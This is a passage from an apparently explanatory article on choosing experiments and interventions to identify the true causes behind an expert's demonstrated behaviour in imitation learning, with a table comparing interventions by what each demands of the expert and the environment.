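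In simulations with ten variables and about 25 arrows, the algorithm made around four errors per graph when the interventions were strong and could fix any number of variables. When effects cancelled, two methods that also rely on conditional independence made about 15 to 19 errors. The algorithm's advantage disappeared when an intervention shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise.

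Less of this is new for demonstrations, because timestamps already give the direction of the action's arrows and the full-conditional test already works despite cancellation. Mazaheri and colleagues show clearly why intervening on one variable at a time isn't enough. For example, an experimenter who switches the walk signal must also hold the pedestrian fixed. The condition also fails for the driver who checks the temperature gauge only when the oil lamp is lit, if the experimenter always holds the lamp off. They also assume there are no hidden common causes.

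An experiment helps most when control is skilled. The output of Kennaway's controller was almost uncorrelated with the variable it responded to. But if an experimenter froze the controller's reading at 1, the output would fall by 100 units a second until the experiment ended. Changing the disturbance during the freeze would not affect the output.

### What each intervention demands

The table lists the interventions in order of what they ask of the expert, starting with the least.

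| Intervention | Needed from the expert | Needed from the environment | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run candidate policies and score them by reward | Nothing new | A reward score and somewhere safe to fail | Which inputs help a clone |
| Randomise the starting state | Ordinary demonstrations | Control of the first moment | Which features to rule out, and how the expert acts in rarer states |
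| Change the conditions | Demonstrations in each condition | Control of something that affects the causes | Causes, if the policy stays the same |
| Ask about states that clones reach | Answers outside the normal flow of the task | Somewhere to run the clones | Which of the rules that disagree in those states is wrong |
| Set some variables and hold the rest fixed | Responses to artificial situations | Control of every candidate variable | Any cause whose effect appears in the settings tried |

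Choosing interventions well can reduce the number needed to identify the causes. According to *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024), a single intervention that affects all the causes can be enough, whereas invariant causal prediction may need as many interventions as there are variables. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) propose rules for choosing each new experiment to identify the causes quickly while keeping invariant causal prediction's guarantee against false causes.

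The last row gives the strongest evidence if the expert still applies the usual rule in artificial situations. It also takes much less work after a passive analysis. If the log settles the role of every variable except the pedestrian and the alert, the experimenter can unplug the alert and leave the other variables alone.

Sometimes changing the setup before a demonstration is enough. Zhao and colleagues' robot failed at new table heights because all its demonstrations used one height. Lowering the table before some demonstrations would have distinguished height above the floor from height above the table, and the demonstrator could have put the pen in the holder as usual.
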